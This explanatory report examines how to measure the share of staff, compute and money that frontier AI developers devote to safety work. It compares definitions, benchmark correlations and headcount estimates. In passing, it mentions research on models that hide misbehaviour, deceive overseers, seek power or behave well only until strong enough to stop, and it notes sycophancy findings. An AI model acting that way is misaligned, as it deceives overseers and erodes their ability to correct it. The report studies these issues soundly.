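# The share of resources that frontier AI developers devote to safety work

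## What does it mean to say that a developer spends a certain share on safety?

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), a set of estimates from a non-profit that tracks the industry, covers five of them: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, which many sources call xAI. These companies say safety matters to them. Their staff, computing power and money are limited, so whatever they devote to safety work cannot go to building a stronger model or serving customers. The safety share is the fraction of a stated total of these resources that a developer devotes to safety work.

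Safety work is work done mainly to reduce harm from AI systems, such as research on making a model pursue the goals its developers intend. Capabilities work is done mainly to enable models to do more, or to do it faster or more cheaply. Some projects serve both purposes, and companies and researchers draw the line in different places.

Outsiders want the figure partly to check what companies say about their priorities. Anthropic's post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) starts from the premise that the world cannot see what happens inside AI labs, and proposes the allocation of computing power as one of three measurements that would help. As a first step towards slowing frontier AI development, Lifland (2026) proposes in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that companies regularly report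 how they divide their computing power between AI research, safety research and outside customers, and that independent auditors check the reports.

Researchers also use the figure to learn whether safety research keeps pace with capabilities research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, point out that AI tools may speed up capabilities research more than safety research, because progress in safety is harder to measure. When a model hides its misbehaviour, it is hard to tell whether a safety method worked. If AI tools do have this uneven effect, a developer could hold its safety share steady for years while its safety research falls behind its capabilities research.

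### People, compute and money

A developer's staff includes researchers and engineers, but also people in sales, law, marketing and operations. Chan and colleagues, who propose counting AI researchers to track automation, exclude all the business staff. They also exclude people who build products on existing models, many of whom are engineers. "Staff", "technical staff" and "researchers" are therefore three different totals.

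Compute is the processing that AI chips do. Analysts measure it in operations, chip-hours, dollars, or chips of a standard type. Epoch AI converts each developer's hardware into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. Its median estimates for December 2025 range from 615,000 for SpaceXAI to about 1.74 million for OpenAI. These estimates cover the compute a developer uses, whether owned or rented; OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs belong to parent companies that also use their chips for other work, so the estimates for those two are imprecise (roughly 1 to 2.5 million for DeepMind).

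Much of a developer's compute goes to experiments, in which staff train and test trial models, often small ones, to find out which ideas are worth using in a large one. A final training run then produces the model that the company releases. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs. It attributes this to frontier companies having many plausible research directions and needing a lot of compute to learn which of them work.

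Running a trained model is called inference. A large part of it serves customers, who ask chatbots questions or have agents write code. Staff also use inference, mainly for the coding and research agents that now do part of the work of building the next model, and developers run some models only to monitor others or to screen requests. Experiments, training and inference can mostly use the same chips. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" in a stock-market filing. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes that filing and presents an economic model of how a developer might divide the pool.

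Money is the one unit in which an analyst can add people and chips together, because it pays for both, but adding them takes guesswork. Epoch AI estimated that running its GPT-5 models cost OpenAI about $4 billion for inference compute and $1 billion for staff. For the staff figure, Epoch had to assume that 40 percent of stock compensation went to running models and the rest to research, because 40 percent of compute went to inference. It is uncertain whether staff are divided in the same way as chips.

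There is good reason to think they often do not, since people and compute can only partly replace each other. A team that is short of chips can design its experiments more carefully or try ideas on small models first. But it eventually has to test those ideas at scale, and extra researchers do not help with that. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats human labour, experimental compute, inference compute and training compute as separate inputs, and a shortage of any one can hold up research.

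Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far the replacement goes. Their measure is the elasticity of substitution, written σ. Above 1, research compute and labour are substitutes, and a firm can make up for a shortage of one with more of the other. Below 1 they are complements, and at zero a firm needs them in fixed proportions. If firms keep their costs down, σ shows in how they react to prices:

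ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/r) + constant

Here K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. When wages rise relative to chip prices, a firm with a high σ shifts strongly towards chips. The two economists fitted this equation to 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and got a σ of 2.58, which means that people and compute are easy to substitute for each other. They then measured compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it could run, which required adding the size of the firm's training runs to the equation. The estimate fell to −0.10, which is not statistically different from zero. Chips had become much cheaper relative to wages, but an experiment at the scale of the newest models had become more expensive.

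Neither estimate deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had no firm-by-firm data on research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every firm in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. Their staff counts also mixed researchers with product and operations staff. Their work does show that nobody has a reliable rate for converting a share of staff into a share of compute. Safety research also usually needs less compute than training a large frontier model, according to Anthropic, as reported in Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). A developer may therefore devote a smaller share of its compute than of its staff to safety, even if its safety staff have all the chips they can use.

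### The fraction and its total

As a formula the safety share is simple:

safety share = resources spent on safety work ÷ a stated total of the same resource

Most of the confusion comes from which total the share is measured against. Suppose an invented company has 5,000 staff, of whom 1,500 are technical and 150 work on safety. It uses 160,000 of its 400,000 chips for experiments and training (its research compute) and the other 240,000 to serve customers. The safety teams use 8,000 of the research chips. The company spends $2 billion a year on staff and $8 billion on chips.

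| Spent on safety | Total | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| 150 people | 5,000 staff | 3% |
| 150 people | 1,500 technical staff | 10% |
| 8,000 chips | 160,000 chips for research | 5% |
| 8,000 chips | 400,000 chips in all | 2% |
| $220 million | $10 billion on staff and chips | 2.2% |

All the rows describe the same company on the same day, yet the highest share is five times the lowest. The last row assumes that safety staff earn the average wage and that a chip costs the same whoever uses it. The share of money is then an average of the staff share and the compute share, weighted by how much the company spends on each: 0.2 × 3% + 0.8 × 2% = 2.2%. If a company spends most of its money on chips, the share of money will be close to the share of compute, however many safety researchers the company hires.

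The range can widen further. Suppose that 900 of the 1,500 technical staff build products. Counting only researchers, as Chan and colleagues do, would leave 600 people, and the same 150 would be 25 percent of them. Everyone counted as working on safety must also be in the total. If 30 of the 150 are policy specialists rather than technical staff, the safety share of technical staff is 120 out of 1,500, or 8 percent. Careful counts also use full-time equivalents, because some people work on safety only part of the time. For example, 100 people who work on safety full time and 100 who work on it half time make 150 full-time equivalents but 200 heads. For a developer inside a larger company, an analyst also has to choose between counting the developer's own staff and the parent company's.

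The safety share of a developer's compute can depend on whether compute is measured in dollars or operations, even when the total stays the same. Epoch AI notes that final training runs keep chips busy more consistently than experiments do, so a dollar spent on experiments may buy fewer operations. A safety team that mostly runs experiments would then have a smaller share of operations than of dollars.

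The total that a share is measured against can also get lost when the figure is repeated. In *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report from September 2026, Soni wrote that safety accounted for about 6 percent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research in one sample week, and 12 percent of the compute used for research that AI itself carried out. Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, gave this as 6 to 12 percent of the company's "computing resources", which a reader would take to include the chips that serve customers. If a developer splits its compute evenly between research and inference, as OpenAI roughly did in 2025 according to figures that Epoch AI cites, 6 percent of research compute is only 3 percent of all compute.

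### Levels, changes, promises and amounts

A statement about safety spending can describe a level, such as "five percent of compute goes to safety", or a change, such as "the company moved five percent of its compute to safety". The second statement doesn't tell readers what share safety now gets. The invented company above gives safety 2 percent of all its compute, so if it moved another 5 percent across, the level would be 7 percent. Proposals for regulation often call for a change. For example, the Washington think tank IFP suggests that when automated AI research passes a risk threshold, developers should have incentives to shift compute and talent out of the risky activities and into safety research or new applications.

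When a developer's safety share changes, the new figure also doesn't show which other shares changed with it. Gan's model assumes an initial split of 50 percent for capabilities research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. In one scenario, safety rises to 14.8 percent and customers drop to 35.2 percent, while capabilities research keeps its 50 percent and the frontier advances on schedule. If the same compute had come from capabilities research, the safety share would be the same, but stronger models would arrive later.

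The choice of total also affects how large a change looks. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, published a mock-up of the kind of disclosure they want from companies. The first version gives 64 percent of all compute to capabilities research and 4 percent to other research, such as safety research. The second cuts capabilities research to 19 percent, raises other research to 11 percent, and gives most of what remains to customers. Other research's share of all compute nearly triples between the two versions, but its share of research compute rises about sixfold, from about 6 percent to about 37 percent, because total research compute shrinks by more than half.

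A promise to devote a share of compute to safety needs to include the date at which the total is measured. Suppose the invented company promises safety 20 percent of the compute it has today, or 80,000 of its 400,000 chips. If its fleet then grows fourfold in a year, as Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's did in both 2024 and 2025, those 80,000 chips will be 5 percent of the new total. Someone who heard "20 percent of compute" and expected 320,000 chips would feel cheated, although the company had kept its word. OpenAI made this kind of pledge in 2023, when it promised research on aligning superintelligent AI 20 percent of the compute it had secured to date, spread over four years.

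A team may not receive all the compute it was allocated, because managers can take it back. Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back Noam Shazeer, one of the best-known AI researchers. Less than two years later, according to the Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, he had to tell one of his teams that Google had cut its compute in favour of another project. The article does not describe this as a safety team, but a safety team's allocation could be cut in the same way. To show that a team received its allocation, a company needs a record of the chip-hours the team used over a stated period.

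Finally, the amount of compute a developer devotes to safety can change while the share stays the same. In Gan's scenario, installed compute doubles every six months, so a constant 5 percent for safety provides twice as much compute after half a year. After a full year, compute has quadrupled, and a developer could cut its safety share from 8 percent to 2 percent without reducing its safety teams' compute. That cut would matter to someone judging the company's priorities, but not to a researcher who just needs a certain number of chips for an experiment. A smaller share at one company can also be more compute than a larger share at another. On Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2025, a hypothetical 2 percent of OpenAI's compute would equal about 35,000 H100s, and 5 percent of SpaceXAI's would equal about 31,000.

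## Which work counts as safety work?

Analysts have not agreed on which projects count as safety work, so their estimates of the safety share at the same laboratory can differ widely. Three definitions cover most of the range, and each broader definition includes everything in the narrower ones.

### Three definitions

The narrow definition covers research on keeping models under human control. Alignment researchers try to make a model pursue the goals its developers intend. Interpretability researchers study the numbers inside a model to work out what concepts it uses and how it reaches its answers. Loss-of-control researchers examine whether a model would deceive its overseers or seek power, and how developers could limit the damage if it did.

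The middle definition adds work on misuse and on deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. Dangerous-capability evaluations test, for example, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Safeguards are the filters, monitors and access rules around a released model. Misuse prevention includes training a model to refuse harmful requests and banning users who keep making them.

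The broad definition adds five kinds of work. Security work stops outsiders from stealing the model or breaking into the company's systems. Privacy work keeps personal data out of training sets and answers, and content moderation removes illegal or abusive material. Fairness work looks for unjustified differences in how a model treats groups of people. Reliability work reduces errors and breakdowns.

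Any large software company does much of the work that a broad definition adds, whether or not it trains AI models. People who worry mainly about losing control of AI will therefore think the broad share includes too much, while people who worry about discrimination will find that the narrow share leaves out what matters most to them. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory chose a broad definition for its count of research papers, Semafor reported in 2024. Glass.ai, a data firm, also used a broad definition when it counted safety staff. Some people in the AI safety field have criticised the trend towards broader definitions.

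### The debate over human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits none of these definitions neatly. People compare or rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers train the first model to give answers with high predicted ratings. This makes a chatbot less likely to offend its users, but also more helpful and so easier to sell. Capability gains like this from work done for safety are called capability spillover.

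Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 and defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). In his view, the simplest plausible way to align a model is to train it on people's judgments of its actions. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought this too expensive to be practical, so they took little interest in its deeper problems, such as a model that behaves well only until it is strong enough to stop doing so. Christiano wanted to get a basic version working so that researchers could study those problems on real systems. More ambitious methods also build on RLHF, such as having two AIs debate in front of a human judge.

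He thought the spillover was small. He argued that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that companies would have developed RLHF anyway as it became more useful. He added that safety researchers were a small part of the field and were not trying to speed it up. His "wild" guess was that his work on RLHF and early language models accelerated AI progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

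Oliver Habryka disagreed in the comments. ChatGPT had just become a huge success, and he thought RLHF was roughly the only difference between it and the older GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities research. He also doubted that others would have done the same work soon. The only other capabilities-focused laboratory that had built its own RLHF system was Anthropic, where many of the same people now worked.

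Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and because the public had not noticed how good language models already were. He thought a model trained on well-written sample dialogues would have had much the same effect. They disagreed less about the size of the effect. Habryka said he was comparing his $10 billion with total AI investment of $200 to $500 billion. Christiano said he could probably accept that, and guessed that without the ChatGPT release, advanced AI would arrive one to four weeks later.

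A commenter then offered Microsoft's Sydney chatbot as a test case, saying that it seemed to have had no RLHF and was too badly behaved to be a viable product. If so, RLHF mattered more commercially than Christiano believed, but the commenter was an outsider guessing at how Sydney was trained. Another commenter argued that the work was at best neutral, because either companies would have developed RLHF anyway or the safety researchers had sped up capabilities. Christiano answered that doing something sooner and differently matters, and that one has to weigh any harm against the benefits. He accepted that one objection would be powerful if true, namely that training on human judgments can never align very capable models, because most of the benefits he claimed would then not be real.

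All these numbers are guesses, most of them by people with a stake in the answer, and nobody can check them by rerunning those years without RLHF. Christiano himself counts RLHF research as alignment research only when there is a specific argument that the project addresses an important failure. Spillover also matters to regulators because, in Gan's model, it changes the cost of a rule on compute shares.

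### Measuring the overlap with capabilities

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tried to replace such arguments with measurement. Their title is their word for presenting capability improvements as progress on safety. They took 26 chat models of the time and a dozen standard capability tests, and put the scores in a matrix B with a row for each model and a column for each test. After bringing all the columns to the same scale, they calculated the first principal component (PC₁), the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. It accounted for about 71 percent of the variation between the chat models. Each model *i* then had a single score:

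capabilities scoreᵢ = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

For each safety benchmark, the researchers calculated the Spearman correlation between this score and the models' safety scores. The correlation measures how similarly two tests rank the same models, from 100 percent for the same order to −100 percent for the reverse order. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another, and they treated anything below 40 percent as low. In the table, a higher safety score always means a safer model.

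| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in oversight research) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating people alike whatever their age, gender or race | 33.2% |
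| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get around a model's refusals | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with models' general capabilities. A developer could raise its scores on those benchmarks just by training a larger model, and then advertise the result as safety progress. More capable models did worse on sycophancy and weapons knowledge.

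The choice of metric for calibration could also reverse the result. A well-calibrated model is right, for example, 70 percent of the time when it is 70 percent sure. One common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, while another had a correlation of only 20.1 percent.

One reader, commenting on the researchers' summary, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (2024), objected that newer models are more capable but have probably also had more safety training. Capability and safety scores could therefore rise together even if safety training caused all of the improvement in safety. One of the researchers agreed that the correlations depend on which models are sampled and do not establish causes. He defended them as a practical first step towards identifying which safety problems will remain as models grow.

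Later studies support the warning about benchmarks but also complicate it. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built a test that separates honesty from accuracy and found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Scores on ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability, positively or negatively, than with other tests of the same concept. Tests of refusing harmful requests and of refusing harmless ones were exceptions. Benchmarks with the same scoring format also tended to correlate more strongly than benchmarks on the same subject, so a correlation may partly reflect how researchers built the tests.

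Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined four safety benchmarks for AI agents in *Safety, or Just Capability?* On one of them, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have outscored five of 21 real models. The correlation between scores on that benchmark and on a general knowledge test was 0.71 with one metric and 0.16 with another. Capability also left much of the variation in safety scores unexplained. On a test of whether an agent avoids carrying out harmful tasks, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.89 and Mistral-Nemo scored 0.35, although the two had similar scores on a difficult science test.

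### Other hard cases

Researchers might use interpretability tools to discover that a model is deceiving its users, or to find out why it keeps making mistakes in arithmetic, and fixing those mistakes makes a better product. Ren, Basart and colleagues did not cover interpretability because it had no well-established benchmarks, so how much interpretability work also improves capabilities is largely a matter of opinion.

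Robustness means that a model keeps working on unusual or hostile inputs. *Safetywashing* gives arguments for and against treating it as part of general capability. A lack of robustness has held back self-driving cars, so a more robust car is also a more capable one, but a person who can tolerate more poison is not more intelligent. The measurements suggest dividing the field. Scores on naturally difficult photographs had a 97.9 percent correlation with general accuracy. On one benchmark of text altered to confuse models, for example with typing errors, the correlation with capability was 65.5 percent. Resistance to jailbreaks and resistance to images subtly altered by an attacker both correlated negatively with capability. Protecting a model against jailbreaks therefore has a good claim to be safety work under the middle definition, while reducing its everyday mistakes fits only the broad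 one.

Automated oversight, which many researchers call scalable oversight, uses AI to help people check work that they cannot judge alone. Its supporters say that nobody could supervise a superhuman model without it. Critics answer that developers will need such feedback anyway to train more capable models, which would make this work capabilities research for a later stage. Ren, Basart and colleagues found that two datasets common in this research, QuALITY and the science test GPQA, mostly measure capability, in that stronger models answer the questions better. This supports the critics less than it seems to, because an oversight experiment can use the same questions to test whether a weaker judge can tell right answers from wrong ones.

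Security reduces the risk that criminals or foreign governments steal a dangerous model. It also protects trade secrets and customer data, and a developer would pay for most of it even if its models were harmless. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) excludes protection against model theft from its survey of published safety research. An analyst could count only the security spending beyond what a normal software company needs, but would first have to estimate that normal level.

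### Four ways to sort the work

Sorting projects by their main purpose fits the ordinary meaning of safety work, but outsiders cannot see purposes, and companies have reasons to describe them favourably. A purpose can also change. RLHF moved from safety research into product development within a few years, as some members of Christiano's team began to apply it to OpenAI's products and that effort became a separate team.

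Ren, Basart and colleagues prefer to classify work by its effect, so safety research should improve safety more than it improves capabilities. This stops a company from counting a larger model as safety work, but a project's effect is often unknown until years later. A careful safety experiment that failed would not count, even though it used staff time and chips. Benchmarks don't solve this problem, because they score whole models, while calculating a safety share requires classifying each project. Effects also depend on how people use a model. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that the capability that makes a model a good chemistry tutor can also help someone do harm.

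Sorting work by team is the easiest method for a company, since it can take the numbers from its staff list. Ren, Basart and colleagues call the method's weakness "safety by association", meaning that people often accept a paper as safety research because a safety team wrote it. The method is just as likely to miss safety work done by other teams, for example when product engineers build the filters against misuse. A reorganisation can also change the safety share without changing anyone's work.

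Outsiders mostly classify research by the topic of published work. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) gave a language model only the titles of companies' publications and had it estimate the probability that each was about safety. Finke rounded each estimate to yes or no, so a paper that was partly about safety counted either fully or not at all. Commenters pointed out that he had missed a separate Anthropic blog on alignment, and that companies rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable.

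Delaney and colleagues did more of the sorting by hand. They looked for papers on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They judged the 80 relevant papers mainly by title and abstract, and put each in the one category that fitted best.

| Category | Aim of the research | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
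| Enhancing human feedback | Train models on better human judgments, including with AI help | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Translate a model's internals into concepts people understand | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | Improve the worst-case behaviour of models | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | Test for dangerous capabilities | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking tendencies | Detect and reduce attempts to gain power | 3 | 4% |
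| Honest AI | Make models report their beliefs accurately | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | Build systems that are safe from the start, for example with formal proofs | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous abilities | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Create small examples of bad behaviour to study | 1 | 1% |
| Multi-agent safety | Reduce risks from AI systems interacting | 0 | 0% |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | Limit the harm a misaligned model can do | 0 | 0% |

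The percentages are shares of the safety papers, not of everything the companies published. Human feedback is the largest category and the most disputed. If robustness, evaluations and unlearning belong to the middle definition rather than the narrow one, 59 of the 80 papers fit the narrow definition if human feedback counts as alignment research, or 28 if it does not count.

### Ten projects under three definitions

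Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 full-time staff working on ten projects. In the table, human feedback counts as capabilities work because its main purpose in this example is to make the chatbot more helpful.

| Project | Staff | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train the next large model | 300 | no | no | no |
| Improve the model's coding | 250 | no | no | no |
| Train the chatbot on human feedback | 80 | no | no | no |
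| Interpretability | 30 | yes | yes | yes |
| Automated oversight | 20 | yes | yes | yes |
| Test models for deception and sabotage | 20 | yes | yes | yes |
| Test for biological and cyber capabilities | 30 | no | yes | yes |
| Build filters against misuse | 50 | no | yes | yes |
| Protect the model and customer data | 120 | no | no | yes |
| Moderate content, reduce bias and errors | 100 | no | no | yes |
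| **Safety share** | **1,000** | **7%** | **15%** | **37%** |

The share rises fivefold from the narrow definition to the broad one. If human feedback counts as safety work, the three figures become 15, 23 and 45 percent. If automated oversight counts as capabilities work instead, the narrow share falls to 5 percent. The share for the same staff can therefore range from 5 to 45 percent, depending on how their work is classified. Counting projects rather than people gives 30, 50 and 70 percent, because this laboratory's safety projects are smaller than its other projects. Finke acknowledges a similar weakness in his count of publications, which gives every publication the same weight.

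Now suppose the laboratory reports the size of its safety division, which contains the human-feedback team and the three projects in the narrow definition. The division has 150 people, or 15 percent, the same as under the middle definition. But 80 of them work on human feedback, while the middle definition instead includes 80 people who test for dangerous capabilities or build filters. Two companies could therefore both report 15 percent even though more than half of the people counted do different work. Compute figures also depend on how companies classify their work. The 6 percent of research compute that Anthropic reported for safety depends on which jobs it labelled as safety.

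## How many people do safety work?

AI companies declined to tell the columnist Parmy Olson how many of their staff work on safety, so she asked the London data firm Glass.ai to estimate the number. Her Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (March 2026), reports that Glass.ai identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. That was about 3.4 percent of the four companies' estimated total of more than 11,000 employees.

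Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for staff who do safety-related work. Its broad definition covered aligning AI tools with human values, keeping them secure and preventing them from driving users into psychosis. To give the companies the benefit of the doubt, it counted people who might work on safety but had generic titles such as "member of technical staff". It also counted safety fellows on temporary contracts and people who take part in bug bounties, in which a company pays for reports of flaws in its systems.

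The true share could be higher or lower. Glass.ai would have missed safety researchers with no public profile, and Olson expects it missed some relevant staff at each company. But bug bounties are often open to outsiders, who would count toward the 373 but not the 11,000 employees. If 50 of the 373 were outsiders, the share would fall to 2.9 percent.

Olson gave a separate figure only for Anthropic, 119 people, which leaves 254 for the other three companies together. Her column did not give Anthropic's total staff, so the company's share can't be calculated from it. The 119 people would be 6 percent of a staff of 2,000, but 3 percent of a staff of 4,000.

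### Could the real share be 10 or 20 percent?

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic told Olson that the estimates were too low, but again declined to give their own. OpenAI said it had large and growing teams working on safety. Google DeepMind said that "an extensive team" contributed to safety across the company. xAI did not reply.

Anthropic gave the most specific answer. It said that safety was part of all its key teams' work, "not siloed into one function", and that the figure of 119 "materially understates" the number of people "whose day job is reducing risks from advanced AI". So Glass.ai may have missed people who work on safety full time, as well as the hours that other staff spend on it.

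The table shows how large either gap would have to be across the four companies, assuming they employ exactly 11,000 people in total. The last column also assumes that Glass.ai found every full-time safety worker and that all other employees work 40 hours a week and spend some of that time on safety.

| Safety share | Safety staff needed | Full-time people missed | Multiple of Glass.ai's count | Or weekly hours from every other employee |
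|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4% | 373 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 5% | 550 | 177 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 10% | 1,100 | 727 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| 20% | 2,200 | 1,827 | 5.9 | 6.9 |

If the true share were 10 percent, Glass.ai would have missed about two full-time safety workers for every one it found. That is conceivable for a method that relies on public profiles, especially where researchers have generic titles. A true share of 20 percent would mean it missed about five for every one it found, which is much harder to believe because the firm deliberately included doubtful cases.

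Part-time work could also close the gap, but everyone would have to contribute, including accountants and sales staff. If only half of the other employees did any safety work, each would need to spend about 5.5 hours a week on it to bring the share to 10 percent, or nearly 14 hours to bring it to 20 percent. Engineers who fix errors or protect customer data might well spend that long on safety under a broad definition, but few would under a narrow one.

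For Anthropic alone, reaching 10 percent would take 200 safety staff if the company has 2,000 employees and 400 if it has 4,000. Those numbers are 1.7 and 3.4 times Glass.ai's count, and "materially understates" could describe an undercount of either size.

Leaving business staff out of the total would also raise the share. If the four companies had 3,730 technical staff, about a third of all their employees, and all 373 people were technical staff, the share would be 10 percent.

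### OpenAI's figure of about 200

In May 2026, Zico Kolter testified in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that about 200 people at the company work on safety, Lopatto and Field (2026) reported in The Verge. Kolter chairs OpenAI's safety and security committee.

The Verge's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026) lists the groups he described:

- The safety systems team works on guardrails and evaluations.
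- The preparedness team handles OpenAI's framework for dangerous capabilities.
- The alignment team helps train models to act in line with human values.
- The model policy team writes the model spec, a document on how OpenAI's models should behave.
- Other teams focus on investigations.

This is close to the middle definition in the previous section.

Court testimony deserves more weight than a press statement because a witness can face cross-examination, but the figure is still rounded and self-reported. The Verge's report doesn't give OpenAI's total staff or explain how Kolter counted people who work on safety part of the time. If OpenAI had 4,000 employees, 200 people would be 5 percent of its staff, compared with 10 percent if it had 2,000.

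Kolter's figure also provides a rough check on Glass.ai's count of 254 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI together. If 200 of them were at OpenAI, only 54 were at the other two, which seems few given that one of them claims an extensive team. If instead half of the 254, or 127, were at OpenAI, Kolter's figure would be about 1.6 times Glass.ai's figure for the company. The same correction at all four companies would give about 590 safety staff, or 5.3 percent. The corrected share would reach 10 percent only if Glass.ai had found no more than about 68 people at OpenAI.

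The comparison is imperfect because Glass.ai used a broader definition than the list of teams suggests, so a broad count at OpenAI could exceed 200. Even so, a true share of around 5 percent of all staff at the four companies fits the available numbers better than 10 percent, and none of them supports 20 percent.

### A narrower count of research teams

Counting only dedicated research teams gives much lower numbers. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, estimated that about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) worldwide work on technical AI safety and another 500 on non-technical areas such as policy, governance and advocacy.

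The technical list has 604 full-time equivalents at 67 active organisations. Anthropic has 40, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta's superintelligence alignment and safety team 5. Together they have 90, or 15 percent of the total. The British government's AI Security Institute has 50, more than any of the companies, and METR, a non-profit that tests models, has 31. The non-technical list adds 10 people each at OpenAI and DeepMind, but has no entry for Anthropic or Meta.

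At the companies, the analyst counted teams that work full time on technical safety or interpretability, such as DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. The analyst consulted team pages, LinkedIn, research agendas, and published work, including the names on it, and then chose a number for each organisation by making what the post's comments call "an intuitive guess".

Several readers thought the results were too low. One was surprised by the small numbers for Anthropic and DeepMind. The analyst agreed that they might be underestimates, since both companies had been growing fast, and added that the method leaves out staff who work on safety only part of the time. Another reader thought that DeepMind's safety team now had more than 40 people.

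A reader also noticed that the analyst's estimate of how many people worked on technical safety in 2016 had risen from fewer than 50 in the 2022 version to more than 100 in the new one. The reader suspected that the analyst kept discovering people who had already been in the field for years. If so, the 2025 count might also be missing many people, and the true number could be 50 to 100 percent higher.

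The analyst said the figures were higher because the new list included more organisations and assumed that each had always been as large as it was in 2025. The earlier version had assumed that organisations started with one person and grew steadily. The new assumption about size inflates the numbers for past years but doesn't affect those for 2025, so the reader's correction is probably too large. Adding missing organisations to the list would not change the figures for Anthropic or DeepMind either. Even with the full correction, Anthropic's 40 FTEs would become 60 to 80, still well below Glass.ai's 119.

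### Why the counts differ for the same company

Most of the difference at Anthropic probably comes from how the two sources define safety work. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* covers research teams, while Glass.ai also looked for people who keep AI tools secure or protect users. Someone who builds filters against misuse and never publishes a paper could appear only in Glass.ai's count. In the previous section's invented laboratory, the broad definition gave about five times as many safety workers as the narrow one, so both counts for Anthropic could be accurate even though they differ threefold.

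The estimates also have different dates. If Anthropic's safety research teams grew by half between the 2025 analysis and March 2026, 40 people would have become 60, and the remaining difference would be only twofold. The difference in units may explain a little more of the gap, since a search of public profiles could count part-time safety workers as full-time.

The gap at OpenAI is far wider, with 15 FTEs in the 2025 analysis and about 200 people in Kolter's testimony. Work on guardrails, model policy and investigations explains much of it. OpenAI's reorganisations may explain some of the rest. Kolter said that other teams now do some of the research once done by the superalignment and AGI readiness teams, which OpenAI dissolved. An analyst who looks for dedicated safety teams could easily miss that work, so 15 is probably too low even for safety research alone.

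Taken at face value, the 2025 figures for Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI add up to 85 FTEs, or 0.8 percent of the 11,000 employees in Glass.ai's estimate. But that estimate also includes xAI's staff and dates from 2026.

### xAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the rest

xAI has the lowest count of any frontier developer. Its AI safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, according to two people who spoke to the Washington Post (Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*). Similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. xAI's team was responsible for preventing major harms, such as users building cyberweapons with the company's chatbot, Grok. A broader count would be somewhat higher, because a small group of senior leaders also oversaw product safety and model behaviour. The social network X had its own safety teams.

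xAI began recruiting more safety staff after Grok produced a wave of sexualised images of real people in early 2026. How many it hired is unclear. *What’s behind the mass exodus at xAI?*, a news report from February 2026, noted that the company's new organisation chart, which Musk had posted on X, did not mention a safety team. A former employee who asked not to be named told the reporter that there was "zero safety whatsoever". An organisation chart can leave out small teams, and former employees may have grievances, so this doesn't prove that xAI had no safety staff. But it fits the Post's account of a very small team, and xAI did not answer the Post's questions.

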